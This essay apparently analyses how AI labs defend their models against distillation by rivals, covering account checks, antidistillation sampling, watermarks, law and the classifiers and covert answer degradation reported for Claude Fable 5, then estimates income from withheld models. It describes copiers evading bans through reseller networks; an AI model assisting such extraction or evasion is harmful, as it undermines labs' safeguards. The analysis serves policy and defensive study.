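### Checking customers and looking for bulk collection

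Labs also try to find out who is buying access. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent buyers had used most. It also built programs to detect signs of distillation in API traffic, such as large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow skill. It began sharing what it found with other labs and cloud companies.

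A usage limit on each account would not catch much copying. In the Alibaba campaign of April to June, each account allegedly averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Labs therefore look for accounts that behave alike or share payment details, and close the whole network at once. 新智元 reports that OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of linked accounts in a week, but the number of bans doesn't measure how many such accounts it misses.

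Customers give up some privacy for this. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from businesses that reach the models through other companies' clouds. It promised to log every time an employee looks at the data, to delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and not to train on it. A law firm or hospital that has promised its clients not to leave copies of their data with outsiders may still have to use a weaker model.

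### Answers that teach less

A lab could also change its model's answers so that they stay useful to readers but harm a student model trained on them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this while the model is writing. The lab doesn't know which student model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

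The lab first measures how badly the proxy does on the skill it wants to protect, and calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would make it worse fastest. It then keeps two versions, the original proxy and one with that harmful change. For each possible next token, it compares how likely the two versions think the token is:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\log p(\text{token};\,\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(\text{token};\,\theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

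Here *θ*ₚ stands for the proxy's weights, *g* for the harmful direction and *ε* for a very small step. A token scores high if the damaged version likes it more than the original does, so training on that token should push a student towards the damaged version. The teacher then picks its next token from adjusted probabilities:

$$p_{\text{new}} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta\right)$$

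The temperature *τ* works as in ordinary sampling, and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher is solving a sum and has three possible next words. With invented numbers and a temperature of 1, the adjustment works like this:

| | *then* | *next* | *rodent* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own probability | 59.99% | 40% | 0.01% |
| Score for harming a student | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probability at *λ* = 1 | 35.5% | 64.4% | 0.04% |
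| Probability at *λ* = 8 | 0.03% | 57.3% | 42.7% |

At the low setting the teacher only swaps one sensible word for another. At the high setting it writes nonsense almost half the time.

The experiments had a similar result. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from a different family than the proxy. Savani and colleagues could make the student perform worse than if it had never trained on the traces, while the teacher still solved 70% of its problems. When they made the teacher's choices more random instead, its accuracy had to fall to 20% to have the same effect on the student. But the traces became less readable as the teacher's accuracy fell. At 82% accuracy, a typical trace read normally apart from a stray phrase about "Stingy Betty". At about 71%, one trace began with the word "fiber" repeated several times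 and a refusal to discuss painting sales, followed by a correct solution to the problem. At 28%, most of the text was gibberish.

Later papers try to reduce this damage. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the few parts of a trace that matter most to a student, so that the rest stays coherent and the change is harder to notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) rewrites the trace after the model has finished it. On one general-knowledge test, students trained on the rewritten traces scored about 10%, close to random guessing.

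*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) moved the work from when the model generates answers to training. The method, CALA, leaves the teacher's weights unchanged and adds a small component that adjusts its token scores. The researchers train this component once, against a proxy, to favour tokens that a student would learn badly from, but only among tokens that are already likely. The lab no longer needs to run the proxy for every customer, and it can make the adjustment stronger or weaker without retraining. The table compares the two methods on school-level word problems.

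| Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy, Antidistillation Sampling | Student's accuracy, CALA |
|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| About 84% | 55.7% | 50.8% |
| About 79% | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| About 65% | 38.6% | 34.2% |

CALA protects somewhat better than Antidistillation Sampling at each level and needs much less compute. It took 31.5 seconds to write a batch of answers that the unprotected teacher wrote in 25.8, while Antidistillation Sampling took 89.2 seconds and almost twice the memory. But neither method offers a good tradeoff at the stronger settings. Between the top and bottom rows, the teacher lost about 25 points of accuracy and the student only 21 or 22, so honest customers lost slightly more than the copier did.

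Final-answer accuracy also doesn't measure whether the reasoning in a trace is sound. Dao and colleagues had 50 traces from each method checked for this, and 36 of the CALA traces passed, compared with 31 from the older method. That difference could easily be chance. A customer who reads the trace to check whether an agent is behaving could be worse off with a misleading trace than with none.

The protection may also be weaker than these tables suggest. Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich found that almost every test of such defences had assumed a passive copier, who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Small, realistic changes to that assumption reversed the conclusion about Antidistillation Sampling. Dao and colleagues tested CALA against a more active copier, and at the strongest setting the student's accuracy rose from 34.2% to 44.6%. The ETH team warns that an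 overrated defence could do more harm than no defence, because lawyers and policymakers would rely on it.

Labs have used some simpler versions. According to Libon and colleagues, a leak of Claude Code's source revealed that Anthropic's API could add descriptions of nonexistent tools to its instructions to the model, and could summarise the reasoning between the model's actions. American security agencies recommend changing answers only when a lab suspects malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. This spares most customers, but any customer the lab wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

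### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying. It lets the lab show afterwards that somebody did. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in 2023 as *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the model leans slightly towards green. A reader doesn't notice, but the lab can count the green words and calculate

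$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where *n* is the number of words, *G* is how many are green, and *γ* is the share that would be green by chance. If half the words should be green and 130 out of 200 are, *z* is 4.2. Ordinary text would reach that about once in 90,000 tries.

A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the same leaning. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues tested this in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024). When they could examine the student's weights, they detected the watermark with very high confidence even if only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, so a lab could run this test on them.

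A positive result would be better evidence than the American companies and agencies have offered so far, because a neutral expert with the key could repeat the test. The result would still be open to dispute, because a watermark can't distinguish answers that a company's staff collected from answers that were already on the web. DeepSeek says its base model got OpenAI's answers from ordinary web pages. The test is also possible only after the student model exists. The drawback for customers is small by comparison, since the watermark only slightly changes the model's choice of words.

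### Contracts and the law

The labs' terms forbid customers from using the labs' products to build competing models. If a customer breaks the terms, the lab can close the account and, in principle, sue for damages. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that bought the model's answers from a reseller can say it never agreed to the terms. An American lab would also have trouble collecting damages from a company whose staff and assets are in China.

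Google calls the distillation of its Gemini models intellectual property theft, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. The article criticizes the complaint as hypocritical because the companies train their own models on other people's writing. Copyright is a poor basis for Google's claim. American copyright protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and a model's answer often has none. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it.

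Trade-secret law fits better, though only in part. A lab can't easily call an answer secret after selling it, and federal law treats reverse engineering as a fair way to learn a secret. The lab has a stronger claim to reasoning that it hides and guards, and perhaps to a very large collection of answers. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a program to take more than 43 million life-insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look them up. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be theft of a trade secret even though each quote was public. A lab could argue that 151 million exchanges are a similar case, but the insurance-quote company had compiled and kept a database, whereas the lab's answers did not exist until the customer asked for them.

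Legal restrictions on copying place little burden on honest customers unless they work on AI themselves. Many companies now train small models for their own use, and they have to guess whether a lab would consider those models competing products.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic combined several of these defences in Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of approved organisations could use, but separate programs called classifiers screen customers' requests. When a classifier flags a request as part of a distillation attempt, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user so. Requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, are handled the same way. The API instead blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the customer has chosen to let another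 model answer.

This protects the lead rather than the whole product. A copier can still train on Opus 4.8's answers, but they contain only what Anthropic was already selling. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the lead was four points on one widely used index of model ability.

Another classifier covers requests about building frontier AI, such as designing the systems that train a large model or the chips it runs on. It targets the other kind of leak, in which a rival uses the model for engineering work instead of collecting its answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives safety as the motive, saying the company worries about speeding up other developers who may not take the same precautions. The classifier also has an obvious commercial benefit, because Anthropic's own researchers can use the full model for work that a competitor's researchers have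 to do with Opus.

At first this last safeguard was invisible to customers. Fable 5 answered such requests itself, but Anthropic altered the prompt or the model's internal workings to make the answers worse. The unofficial wiki jc-aiwiki cites the original document's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The secrecy turned out to matter more than the number of people affected. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, called it "shockingly hostile", because a researcher whose experiment failed would not know whether the idea or the model was at fault. Two days after the release, Anthropic switched to the visible fallback.

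That episode limits what a lab can do with altered answers. Secretly degrading answers probably hinders a copier more than a visible fallback does, because the copier trains on bad material without knowing it. But it also makes every customer wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate, and a company that sells reliability can't tolerate much of that doubt. With a visible fallback, honest customers can complain about mistakes, but copiers also learn that the lab has noticed them.

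Fewer than 5% of sessions trigger any fallback, but some of those fallbacks are mistakes. Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company had been "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so some legitimate work would go to Opus. *Behold Mythos!* also objects to the principle, comparing the rule on AI development to Microsoft forbidding anyone to use Windows to write software that competes with its own. The comparison is fair for that rule but works less well for distillation, because nobody can make a substitute for Windows by collecting what appears on the screen.

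It is harder to say whether the distillation classifier works. Anthropic's launch post gives detailed test results for the hacking classifier, including more than 1,000 hours of outside attempts to break it, but none for the distillation classifier. Anthropic later found only one distillation case involving its most capable models, but Fable 5's price, twice that of Opus, may have helped deter copying. The rule on AI development also leaves a gap, because much of the work at an AI lab is ordinary programming, which any customer can use Fable 5 to do.

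### Selling something other than the best model

A lab can also protect a capability by keeping its best model internal and selling a smaller one distilled from it. Customers get much of the ability at a lower price, and rivals can imitate only the smaller model. But the lab gives up the premium that customers pay for the best model. At Anthropic's prices, a lab would have to sell five times as many output tokens from a model like Sonnet 5.5 to match the revenue from Fable 5.1, although each token would cost less to produce.

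OpenAI sells distillation as a service. Since October 2024, its API has let customers train its smaller models on the answers of its larger ones. The customer gets a cheap, specialized model, but the weights stay on OpenAI's computers.

Selling finished products gives a lab more control than selling API access. A coding assistant or research tool can run many steps on the lab's computers and show the customer only the result, and the lab can see what the customer is trying to do. A rival gets one finished piece of work for each task it pays for, so building a training set this way is slow. But the result is still text or code, and a rival's engineers can still use the product for their own work, as MiniMax's allegedly did with Claude Code. Giving up API sales would also be expensive for a company like Anthropic, which gets most of its revenue from customers who pay by use.

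A less drastic option is to launch the product first and open the API later. OpenAI released deep research, a tool that writes long reports from web sources, to ChatGPT subscribers in February 2025 and to API customers that June. OpenAI said it was concerned about mass persuasion, not copying, but the delay would also have slowed bulk collection. MiniMax allegedly switched to a new Claude model within a day, so a few months without an API could matter, although a lab can't gain much more time than the delay lasts.

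### Charging rivals for the right to copy

In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital proposes that labs sell the right to train on their models' answers. American labs now forbid other companies to do this, while Chinese labs allow it. Western start-ups therefore train on answers from Chinese models, some of which were allegedly trained on answers from American ones. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the later training of its model Inkling. Alibaba's Qwen was the base for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026.

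Under the proposal, a frontier lab would sell training rights to verified companies in the West and allied countries. The rights would cover particular skills, excluding the most dangerous ones in biology and hacking, and would apply to models somewhat behind the lab's best. The lab would meter how much each buyer took and audit what the buyer did with it. If labs refused to offer these rights, the government could make offering them a condition of large federal contracts.

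A licence appeals to the lab mainly because it could charge more. At ordinary API rates, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would have brought in at most about $38 million, because those rates reflect what an answer is worth to a reader. The price of a licence could reflect what the answers are worth to someone training a model. If copying cuts the compute needed severalfold, as Epoch AI guesses, a buyer facing a $300 million training bill might save $200 million and pay a good part of that for the licence.

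The lab would be helping a competitor, so the delay before licensing matters as much as the price. Followers usually lag by three to eight months, so many rivals could nearly match a model older than that without a license. If the lab licensed its newest model instead, it would be selling its lead. Sequoia would also let buyers publish the weights of the models they train, so anyone could learn from them, including the companies that the scheme is meant to exclude. Sequoia has a financial interest in the outcome because it has invested in Reflection AI, one of the open-model developers that the essay praises and a likely buyer of such rights.

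### Resellers, and the value of delay

These measures depend on the lab dealing directly with the company that wants the answers, and often it doesn't. The accused Chinese labs allegedly bought access to Claude from proxy services, which resell it through large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Identity checks and terms of service then apply to the account holder instead of the company that wants the answers, and that company has no reason to buy a licence when it can get the same answers at the ordinary price. Sequoia Capital concedes that enforcement will make copying slower and more expensive for Chinese companies but will not end it.

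The objection is weaker against defences that act on the answers. A reseller's customers can't see hidden reasoning either, a watermark survives the resale, and if a lab sells only a smaller model, the reseller can't pass on a better one. The objection partly applies to the classifiers in Fable 5, which can assess a single request by its content but need to connect many accounts to detect a campaign.

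OpenAI's stated aim, according to 新智元, is only to make copiers get less material, pay more for it and wait longer. That may be enough, because models go out of date quickly. By the autumn Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.1, so a rival that needed an extra four months to copy Fable 5 would have matched a model that customers were leaving.

The defences also seem to cost much less than withholding. If Anthropic had lost 5% of its third-quarter revenue to its safeguards, it would have given up about $850 million. That estimate is deliberately high, since most customers who hit a fallback still get an answer and many never use Fable. Holding back its new models for the same quarter might have cost $5.4 billion, based on the earlier guess that sales would have stayed flat. To justify the difference, a lab would need to expect a much longer lead from withholding than from the defences. For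 the distillation classifier, at least, nobody outside Anthropic knows how many weeks of lead it adds.

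## Can a lab earn money from a model that no outsider can use?

A lab can earn money from a model that no outsider can use, for example by selling software or medicines the model produces, or by using it to trade in financial markets. The estimate that Anthropic would have lost $5.4 billion by holding back its newest models for a quarter assumes that those models would have earned nothing. To replace all the revenue from its customers in the second quarter, Anthropic would have needed to earn $11.6 billion from hidden models.

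### Software built with the model

In Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026), the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues that labs might soon prefer to sell products rather than access to their models. He reasons that one or two labs with a long lead can sell access at a high markup, while several evenly matched labs have to compete on products because access becomes cheap. Kantrowitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in between, with a narrow lead, and thinks their best move may be to keep their strongest models to themselves and build products that nobody can build with older ones. He thinks they could easily take business from established software companies, which are slowed down by old products and rigid organisations. Renting out the same models would let everyone else compete for that business too.

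Kantrowitz admits that this would probably wreck a lab's API revenue just as the lab was preparing to sell shares. Sam Altman rejected the idea the same week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands".

Kantrowitz's examples of labs moving into products include Claude Code and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. Claude Code reached $1 billion of annualised revenue six months after its general release in May 2025, so a lab can sell a product quickly. But a rival can subscribe to Claude Code and collect the model's answers. To keep the model hidden, the lab would have to sell ordinary software that the model wrote and that runs without it. Adobe, which has sold design software since the 1980s, took in about $24 billion in its 2025 financial year. A lab would have to earn revenue at almost twice Adobe's rate to match Anthropic's second quarter.

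A hidden model can also give a lab a head start on products it already planned. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September 5 post in which Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, wrote that OpenAI's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. His team became so productive with it that they moved some plans up by six months, from the middle of 2027 to OpenAI's next developer conference.

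Sottiaux was praising a model that his company had just put on sale, and he gave no measurements. If he is right, OpenAI gained up to six months of sales from whatever it ships early. For a product that earns $1 billion a year, that is a one-time gain of up to $500 million. A lab that kept its model private for longer could repeat this with one product after another, and $1–5 billion a year seems a generous guess for the first few years.

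Competitors would notice a burst of new products from a small staff. They could also buy the software and reverse-engineer it, which would show them how it works but not how the lab trained the model that wrote it.

### Drugs and other discoveries

When Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it withheld the model's code and weights. The model predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and the small molecules used in most drugs. Researchers could use it for non-commercial work through a free website, with a daily limit and a short list of permitted molecules, and the terms forbade them to train similar models on the results. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that is also part of Alphabet, could use the full model commercially. After researchers protested, DeepMind released the code that November and offered academics the weights for non-commercial use.

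The restrictions did not hold off competitors for long. The start-up Chai Discovery released a comparable model in September 2024, and a group at MIT followed in November with Boltz-1, which companies could use freely. Both teams used DeepMind's paper, which explained AlphaFold 3's design in detail. Isomorphic has since built a proprietary system, IsoDDE, which also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

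Isomorphic's history shows how slowly drug development brings in money. Alphabet founded the company in 2021. In January 2024 its first two partners, Eli Lilly and Novartis, agreed to pay a combined $82.5 million upfront and up to $2.9 billion more if the work succeeded. Isomorphic still had only preclinical results, from before any human trials, when it announced a $5 billion funding round in November 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It hopes to start its first trials by the end of 2026, a year later than it once planned, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026). Investors have now put in $7.7 billion, more than ninety times what the first two partners paid upfront.

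Two days after the funding round, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another collaboration, with the drug company MSD. Deals like this are the realistic source of early income, perhaps $100–500 million a year for a successful lab. Sales of its own drugs would come much later. The trade group BIO found that between 2011 and 2020 only about 8% of drugs that entered trials were approved, and that approval took an average of 10.5 years from the first trial. A better model might raise the success rate, but doctors would still have to follow patients in trials for months or years.

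The eventual revenue from a drug can be large. MSD's cancer drug Keytruda, the best-selling medicine of 2024, brought in $29.5 billion that year. But even that averages $7.4 billion a quarter, less than two-thirds of what customers paid Anthropic in the second quarter.

Some impressive discoveries earn almost nothing by the standards of a large AI lab. In September 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model and about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, though Liberty mentions a dispute over the credit. The problem carries a $1 million prize, about as much as Anthropic took in every eleven minutes in the second quarter.

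Discoveries are also hard to sell quietly. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and companies have to register most drug trials publicly. A rival could see which molecules the lab was developing and might suspect that the lab had an unusually good model. American patent law requires a human inventor, so the lab might not get a patent on something its model invented without human help.

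### Financial trading

Trading is a natural use for a hidden model because the model's advantage disappears once everyone has it. A trader who works out that a share is underpriced can buy it until the price catches up. If other traders have the same model, they buy too, and the price catches up before anyone makes much. The lab's own buying also pushes the price up, which limits its profit even if no one else has the model.

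Medallion, a fund run by the late mathematician Jim Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, is the benchmark for this kind of trading. Renaissance looks for statistical patterns in prices. Medallion's returns before fees averaged 66% a year from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The Economist's *A life’s rich tapestry* puts the fund's total trading profits at $100 billion.

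Simons believed that Medallion's methods would stop working if the fund grew too big (Oster and Burton, 2024, *The 'Quant King' who shook the world of hedge funds*). He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed all outside investors in 2005, and paid out the profits every year to keep the fund at around $10 billion. If it could have reinvested $10 billion at 66% a year for ten years, it would have had about $1.6 trillion.

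Large orders push prices against the trader. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024) measures this effect using eight years of records from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The price moves roughly in proportion to the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. That larger move applies to four times as many shares, so it costs the trader about eight times as much in total.

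*Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (2014) gives a general formula for the resulting profit. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{profit} = mD - kD^n$$

where *D* is the amount traded, *m* is the gain per dollar before the trader's own orders move the price, *k* measures how easily the price moves, and *n* is greater than 1. The square-root law makes *n* equal to 1.5. Suppose a trader expects to gain 1% and loses 0.1% to price movement on a $1 million order:

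| Amount traded | Gain before moving the price | Cost of moving the price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $32,000 | $68,000 |
| $44 million | $440,000 | $292,000 | $148,000 |
| $100 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Profit is highest at a trade size of about $44 million, where the trade's own effect on the price uses up two-thirds of the gain. At $100 million, it uses up all of the gain. *Market force, ecology and evolution* assumes a cost that rises more steeply with trade size, with *n* equal to 2, and compares the peak to a carrying capacity, the largest population a habitat can support.

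A better model would raise that peak. If the trader in the example could expect a gain of 2%, the best amount to trade would be four times as large and the profit eight times as high. So a lab has some reason to hope it could beat Medallion. But much of the gain comes from other traders' mistakes, and traders who kept losing to the lab would change their methods or stop trading.

Some firms earn as much from trading as Anthropic earns from customers. Hudson River Trading had revenue of $11.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost the same as Anthropic's, and a net profit of $7.4 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Hedgeweek reported separately that the firm had roughly $20 billion of its own capital to trade with at the end of a recent quarter. Anthropic's reserve is several times that. Jane Street, with only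 3,500 employees, took in $39.6 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026).

A lab could not easily copy these firms. They make small amounts on huge numbers of trades, many of them within milliseconds, and they have spent more than twenty years building the systems to do it. A large language model is too slow for that and would be more useful for reading news and company accounts. Jane Street's total also includes gains on its investments in other companies, such as Anthropic.

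Trading income is also unreliable. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, partly through its stake in a hedge fund that had bet on AI (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). A lab that depended on trading could lose its compute budget in the same month investors turned against AI companies.

DeepSeek is the best-known lab to have started with money from trading. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also owns most of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for DeepSeek's early research. High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, and one investor estimated the firm's revenue at more than $700 million, according to The Edge Singapore's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). That revenue would have paid for less than a week of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter of 2026.

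Even DeepSeek, which spends far less, now needs more money than the fund, High-Flyer, can provide. In June 2026 it raised more than $7 billion in its first round with outside investors (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). By August it was seeking more, and eight of High-Flyer's nine products had lost money in July (Hedgeweek, *DeepSeek seeks new capital*).

If a lab matched the Medallion fund's returns, it could earn about $6.6 billion a year on $10 billion of capital. Medallion has averaged closer to $3 billion a year in profit since 1988, because the fund was small at first. Its first two years were mixed. A lab might start trading within months, but it would struggle to test a language model on old prices, since the model's training data may include what happened next.

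Renaissance kept its methods secret for decades. Competitors tried to copy its Medallion fund and failed, and Simons said that American regulators studied the firm after the Madoff fraud and found nothing. A publicly traded lab would have less privacy because it would have to include any large trading profits in its quarterly accounts, and analysts would ask where they came from.

### Lower costs

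A lab can use a hidden model to reduce its own bills. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write many versions of a program, tests them automatically and builds on the best ones. In May 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing capacity. Google had used the rule for more than a year by then, so it was saving money before competitors heard about it. AlphaEvolve also found a way to run one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

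Cutting Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 by 0.7% would have saved about $70 million, or $280 million a year. Newer models may save more. Liberty reports that Codex, using Astra, wrote programs for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip that ran 1.5–1.8 times as fast as the experts' versions. If everything on Anthropic's computers ran 1.5 times as fast, the company could do the same work with a third less compute and save $3.3 billion a quarter.

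That is far too optimistic, because OpenAI measured only selected parts of a model, and speeding up some parts leaves the others as the bottleneck. Even a 10% saving, about $4 billion a year, would be fourteen times the share that Google recovered with its scheduling rule.

A lab gets these savings whether or not it sells the model. Withholding the model only stops competitors from using it to make the same savings. A lab with no customers would also have less to save on, because it would have no costs for serving them.

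Outsiders would find lower costs very hard to spot. The lab's accounts might show more revenue for each dollar of compute, but higher prices or cheaper chips would have the same effect.

### Payment by result

OpenAI's finance chief expects more customers to pay by results. A lab could charge this way without giving customers access to the model. For example, a bank might give the lab an old computer system to rewrite, and pay once the new one passed an agreed set of tests. The lab could then base its price on what the work was worth to the bank instead of how much text the model processed.

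Sierra sells customer-service agents and charges mainly for the cases they resolve. It reached $100 million in annualised revenue in November 2025, after 21 months. A lab trying to hide its model couldn't copy that business, because anyone with a complaint could talk to the model. It would have to stick to work that ends in a finished product, like the bank's new system.

The consulting firm Accenture gives an idea of the market's size. It had about 780,000 staff and took in roughly $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, about as much per quarter as Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A lab that won a tenth as much business would earn $7 billion a year. But large companies often take months to agree a contract, and a lab paid by results would have to cover the cost of its failures.

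Clients would also learn something about the model. A bank that received two years' worth of programming in a week would guess that the lab had used something better than the models on sale, and it might well mention this to competing labs that wanted the bank's business.

### How much this could replace

The table puts these estimates together. They are rough guesses for a lab's first few years, each based on one or two companies.

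| Source of income | Annual income | Time to first income | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software built with the model | $1–5 billion | 3–12 months | Many new products from a small staff |
| Discoveries | $0.1–0.5 billion | 1–2 years from partners, 10 or more from drug sales | Patents, trials and partnerships |
| Trading | $3–7 billion | 6 months to 2 years | Unusual profits |
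| Lower costs | $0.3–4 billion | Weeks to months | More revenue per dollar of compute |
| Payment by result | $0.1–7 billion | 6–12 months | Work finished unusually fast |
| Total | $4.5–23.5 billion | | |

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $46 billion a year. The low total is a tenth of that and the high total about half. To reach the high total, a lab would have to do well in five businesses at once. The comparison slightly understates the hidden model's relative value, because savings and trading gains are nearly all profit, whereas Anthropic spends about 15 cents to serve each dollar of sales.

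A lab that held back only its newest model would have less income to replace. At $5.4 billion a quarter, Anthropic would have needed $21.6 billion a year, just within the range. But some of the income in the table would not be extra, since a lab that sold the model could still use it to cut costs and write software. These figures exclude the value of faster AI research, which may matter more to a lab than any of them.

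### A model that could run whole businesses

The estimates also assume that the lab's staff would manage all this work, which limits how much the lab could take on. The strongest case for hoarding is that a sufficiently capable model would remove this limit. If a model could find customers, design a product, hire contractors and keep the accounts, the lab could start as many companies as its chips could support.

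The lab could also earn much more from each job by keeping the model to itself. Suppose accountants charge $2,000 to prepare a company's tax return, and the model can do the work for $20 of compute. If the lab sells access for $50 per return, it makes $30. The accountants keep most of the benefit at first, but once they all have the model, competition forces their fees down and the benefit passes to their clients. If the lab instead opens its own accounting firm and doesn't sell access, it can undercut other accountants by charging $1,500 and make $1,480 per return, almost fifty times as much. It can do this for as long as nobody else has a similar model.

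Power companies sell electricity to carmakers instead of making cars, because carmakers know far more about cars. Arrow similarly doubted that inventors who keep information to themselves can use it as well as others could. The argument for keeping a model private depends on the model matching the expertise of people already in the business.

Even then, the lab's accounting firm would need a great many customers, and most companies don't hand their taxes to a firm they have never heard of. Anthropic's sales brought in almost $10 billion in the second quarter after the cost of serving customers. To match that rate, a group of ordinary businesses with a 10% profit margin would need sales of about $390 billion a year, nearly as much as Apple sold in its 2025 financial year. The lab might also lose customers for its older models, because those customers would be buying from a company that was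 trying to take their business.

Many businesses also need licences, including those that take deposits, practise law, audit accounts or sell medicines, and the rules often require qualified people to take personal responsibility. Others need factories, warehouses or staff who visit customers. Liberty argues that an AI company's advantage depends on both how good a model is and how well the organisation uses it. By that reasoning, a bank with last year's model might easily beat a lab that has a newer model but no experience of running a bank.

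All this takes time, and rivals may catch up first. They are only three to eight months behind, so a lab could spend most of its lead waiting for its first licence, even if hiding the model extended that lead by a few months. Trading and simple software could make money sooner.

A lab might keep its customers after losing its technical lead, which would make a short lead more valuable than it looks. Brands, licences and sales staff (complementary assets, in Teece's sense) can outlast an invention. But a lab starting a bank or a drug company would be competing with firms that already had those assets, as EMI was with its scanner.

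Running many businesses would also make the model much harder to hide. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside a company produces none of the user reports, independent research or press coverage that follow a public release. California requires large developers to give the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential. So a lab could probably hide a model that only wrote code for its own engineers. But if the model ran fifty companies, each would have a registered owner, a bank account and customers, and people would start to wonder how the companies managed with so few employees.

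## When does withholding a model pay better than selling it?

Income from running businesses with a hidden model would replace at most about half of what Anthropic's customers pay. To make up the rest, a lab that withholds a model needs some other benefit, such as a longer lead over its rivals or faster research. A rough calculation can show how large that benefit would have to be.

### A break-even rule

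Withholding a model pays better than selling it if

$$Lv + (m-1)S > P + K$$

The left side is what the lab gains by withholding the model, and the right side is what it gives up. The table applies the rule to a lab about the size of Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The lab withholds its newest model for three months and keeps selling its older ones.

| Term | Meaning | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
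| *L* | Extra lead, or how much longer the first rival takes to catch up because the lab withheld the model | 2 months |
| *v* | Profit from each extra month of lead | $1.3 billion |
| *S* | Cost of the compute that the new model's customers would have used | $1.4 billion |
| *m* | Value of the research that one more dollar of compute produces | $2 |
| *P* | Profit the new model would have added | $4.0 billion |
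| *K* | Rise in the cost of capital, or what the lab loses because investors offer worse terms | $1.0 billion |

The profit figure starts from the earlier guess that, without its newest models, Anthropic's sales would have stayed flat and been $5.4 billion lower in the quarter. The example assumes that each dollar of those sales would have cost 25 cents to serve. That is more than Anthropic's average of 15 cents, because the company was renting expensive extra chips. The lab still pays for the compute it frees, so using that compute for research is a gain only if the research is worth more than the compute cost. This is why the rule uses *m* − 1.

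If the lab raises $20 billion during the year and slower growth lowers its share price by 5%, it loses about $1 billion through the higher cost of capital. The example also values an extra month of lead at a full month of the new model's profit. This overstates the value of the lead, because a lab can keep selling a model after a rival matches it.

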